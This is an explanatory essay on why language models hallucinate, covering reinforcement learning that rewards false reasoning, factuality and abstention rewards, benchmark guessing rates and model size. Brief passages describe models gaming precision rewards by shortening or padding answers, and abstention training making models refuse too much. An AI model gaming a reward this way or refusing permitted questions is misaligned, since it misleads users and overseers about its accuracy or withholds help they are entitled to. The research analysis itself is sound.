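Gao expected imitation to teach a model to guess because the model copies a writer who knows more than it does. In reinforcement learning, the model no longer copies such a writer, but Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that a model can also learn falsehoods from its own writing.

The training used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and an automatic check rewards those with the right final answer. Training then makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including the reasoning before the answer. In one illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona and 3,000 meters tall. Rewarding that attempt also makes the model more likely to repeat the false claims.

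The strength of the push depends on how rare success was. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a share $q$ of the attempts is correct, the usual formula gives each correct attempt a weight of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

Each successful attempt gets a weight of 0.58 when six out of eight succeed and 2.65 when only one does. A false claim in the only successful attempt at a hard question is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly.

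Atmakuru and Goyal trained six Qwen and Olmo models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and another 3,609 about articles and short books that the models had first studied. For each training question with both right and wrong attempts, they took a right one and had GPT-4.1 mini find a false claim in its reasoning. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false claim. They made each claim one of four options in a multiple-choice question, which they put to copies of the model saved at eight points during training.

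If the claim $h$ first appeared just after copy $p$, its memorization score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h),$$

where $a(M_j, h)$ is 1 if copy $j$ chooses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and $T$ is the last copy. For example, if copy 2 doesn't choose the claim but three of the six later copies do, the score is 0.5.

On average, the models chose the rewarded false claims 4.83 percentage points more often after training on them. The rise was only 0.17 points for false claims the models had made about questions outside the training set. The increase was larger on harder questions, consistent with the formula, and most of it remained after a second pass of training.

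On the trivia questions, the models learned retracted false claims about as well as the others, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. So a reasoning step can survive reinforcement learning without helping to reach the right answer, as long as it appears in an attempt that succeeds.

The models also rejected these claims less often. When "None of the above" replaced one of the other wrong options, they chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training with the reward. In the worst case, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate fell from 41.6% to 24.0%.

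Choosing a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't treat their scores as rates of hallucination in ordinary answers. They did find that the probability of writing the claims rose sharply right after the reward. But over two passes the models also improved on new questions, by about 3 points on the trivia and 9 on the texts, so the training didn't make them less accurate overall.

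The comparison with questions outside the training set doesn't rule out that training on a question might make the model more likely to choose any claim related to it, true or false. A better control would be false claims that appeared only in unsuccessful attempts at the same questions, since training discourages those attempts.

A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the average score by only 0.52 points in the tests on articles and books, but the penalty's weight was very low, at 0.001. Shi and colleagues used a weight of 0.25 when they had models rehearse their own long answers, and that preserved most of the models' abilities. The two penalties work differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a stronger penalty could still reduce the memorization.

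### Rewarding accuracy itself

A reward for the final answer doesn't measure the accuracy of the other claims, so an obvious remedy is to reward a model for the accuracy of everything it writes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains why this is hard with long answers. Earlier attempts to reward precision tended to make answers shorter and less detailed. If the reward also counts detail, the model may learn to inflate the count.

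The choice of reward can reverse which answer a model learns to prefer. Take the two biographies in the earlier example based on GPT-4o's precision, one with 12 claims and the other with 60:

| Reward | Average for 12 claims | Average for 60 claims | Answer it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.945 | 0.905 | the short one, slightly |
| 1 if nothing is false, otherwise 0 | 0.51 | 0.0025 | the short one, strongly |
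| +2 for each true claim, −3 for each false one | about 21 | about 92 | the long one |

Researchers have tried several ways to balance these effects. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one reward that combines precision with detail and relevance, so that the model can't score well just by writing very little. Another is all-or-nothing and penalizes an answer if any part of it conflicts with retrieved evidence. Both methods also keep the model close to a reference model, which should limit how far it can move toward saying almost nothing.

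*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a prepared checklist of facts for each question. It adds a reward for answers people would prefer and a penalty for excessive length. The checklist protects coverage by giving the model facts to include, and the length penalty discourages padding.

Training can improve accuracy without reducing coverage. Kang and colleagues used the reward in the table's last row to raise precision on short biographies without reducing the number of true claims.

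Developers can more easily reward a model for declining to answer when the questions are short and factual. According to *TIAR* (2026), an earlier study reduced hallucination by 19.1% by using three reward levels instead of two. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

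The size of that reward matters. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with an ordinary check on answers tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain, while methods that explicitly teach abstention often make them refuse too much. Olmo 3 did not become less likely to abstain, as its refusals on biographies rose slightly during reinforcement learning. It had learned most of these refusals in preference tuning, so reinforcement learning evidently need not undo an earlier tendency to refuse.

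### How often current models guess

The leading models of late 2026 still guess, but at very different rates. The usual comparison comes from a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

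$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The guessing rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it either answered wrongly or did not answer. The name is fair, although the rate also counts errors that the model has firmly learned.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. For October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table compares these with earlier results from VentureBeat and Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others.

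| Developer | Early 2026 | September 2026 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 51% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 92%; GPT-6 Astra, 51% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 58% | not given | Claude Opus 5.5, 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 88% | not given | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

OpenAI's guessing rate hasn't fallen steadily as its models have improved. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed far more than the older GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra then guessed less than Sol and answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Google's rate had already dropped by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Such large changes between capable models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

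Reasoning effort also affects how often a model guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon had a guessing rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, and training can't explain the difference because the model was the same.

A high guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the revised test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is right answers minus wrong ones. It must therefore have been wrong on about 12 questions in 100 and declined or only partly answered about 9, which makes its guessing rate about 57%, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the benchmark first appeared, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

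Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing. The firm's overall ranking combines nine tests, and this benchmark contributes 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that can answer 60 questions out of 100, and would be right on a quarter of the rest if it guessed, earns 7 points towards the ranking by guessing, all for accuracy. It earns 11 by declining, with 6 for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the ranking partly to lower hallucination.

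None of these figures isolates the effect of imitation, because a developer may change the pre-training text, the target answers and the rewards together between releases. Measuring that effect would require two models that differ only in their target answers, as in Becker and colleagues' experiments. The questions also call for short answers, and a model that declines to answer many of them might still invent details when writing a biography.

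Some errors would remain even if models never guessed. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. A model that recommends walking has surely learned that a car wash needs a car, but its answer follows the usual link between short distances and walking. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of the questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

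### Whether larger models are safer

Imitation may do less harm to larger models. Ghosh and colleagues found that larger models' word choices shifted less from those of their base models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. This makes sense because a larger model already gives many of the target tokens a high probability, so training on those tokens changes the model less. It also knows more facts, so it would have to guess fewer of the claims in the same training set.

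But a small shift in words doesn't guarantee a small change in accuracy. With 326,000 examples, full fine-tuning scored 0.37 points lower than LoRA for factuality in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.68 points lower in the 70-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model had shifted less. These grades are doubtful evidence about knowledge because the learning rate was high, but they don't suggest that a smaller shift protected the larger model.

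Ghosh and colleagues also found that chat models trained with human feedback stay about as close to their base models as LoRA models do. The answers users see could still change a lot, because once a model has begun a refusal, its base model will probably continue it in much the same words. A model could therefore switch from inventing an archer's life to declining to describe her, with only the first few tokens counting as shifted.

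In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, the larger Qwen model did not consistently memorize less than the smaller one. On the articles and books, the memorization score was 5.85 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.44 for the 30-billion-parameter model, but on the trivia questions the larger model scored higher, 3.77 to 3.19.

A small model can also have a low guessing rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8% on the revised AA-Omniscience, the third lowest of all the results. If such a model could answer only 10 questions in 100 correctly, it would give about 7 wrong answers and leave most of the other questions unanswered. Claude Fable 5.2 gives more wrong answers, about 12 in 100, but it also gives 79 right ones.
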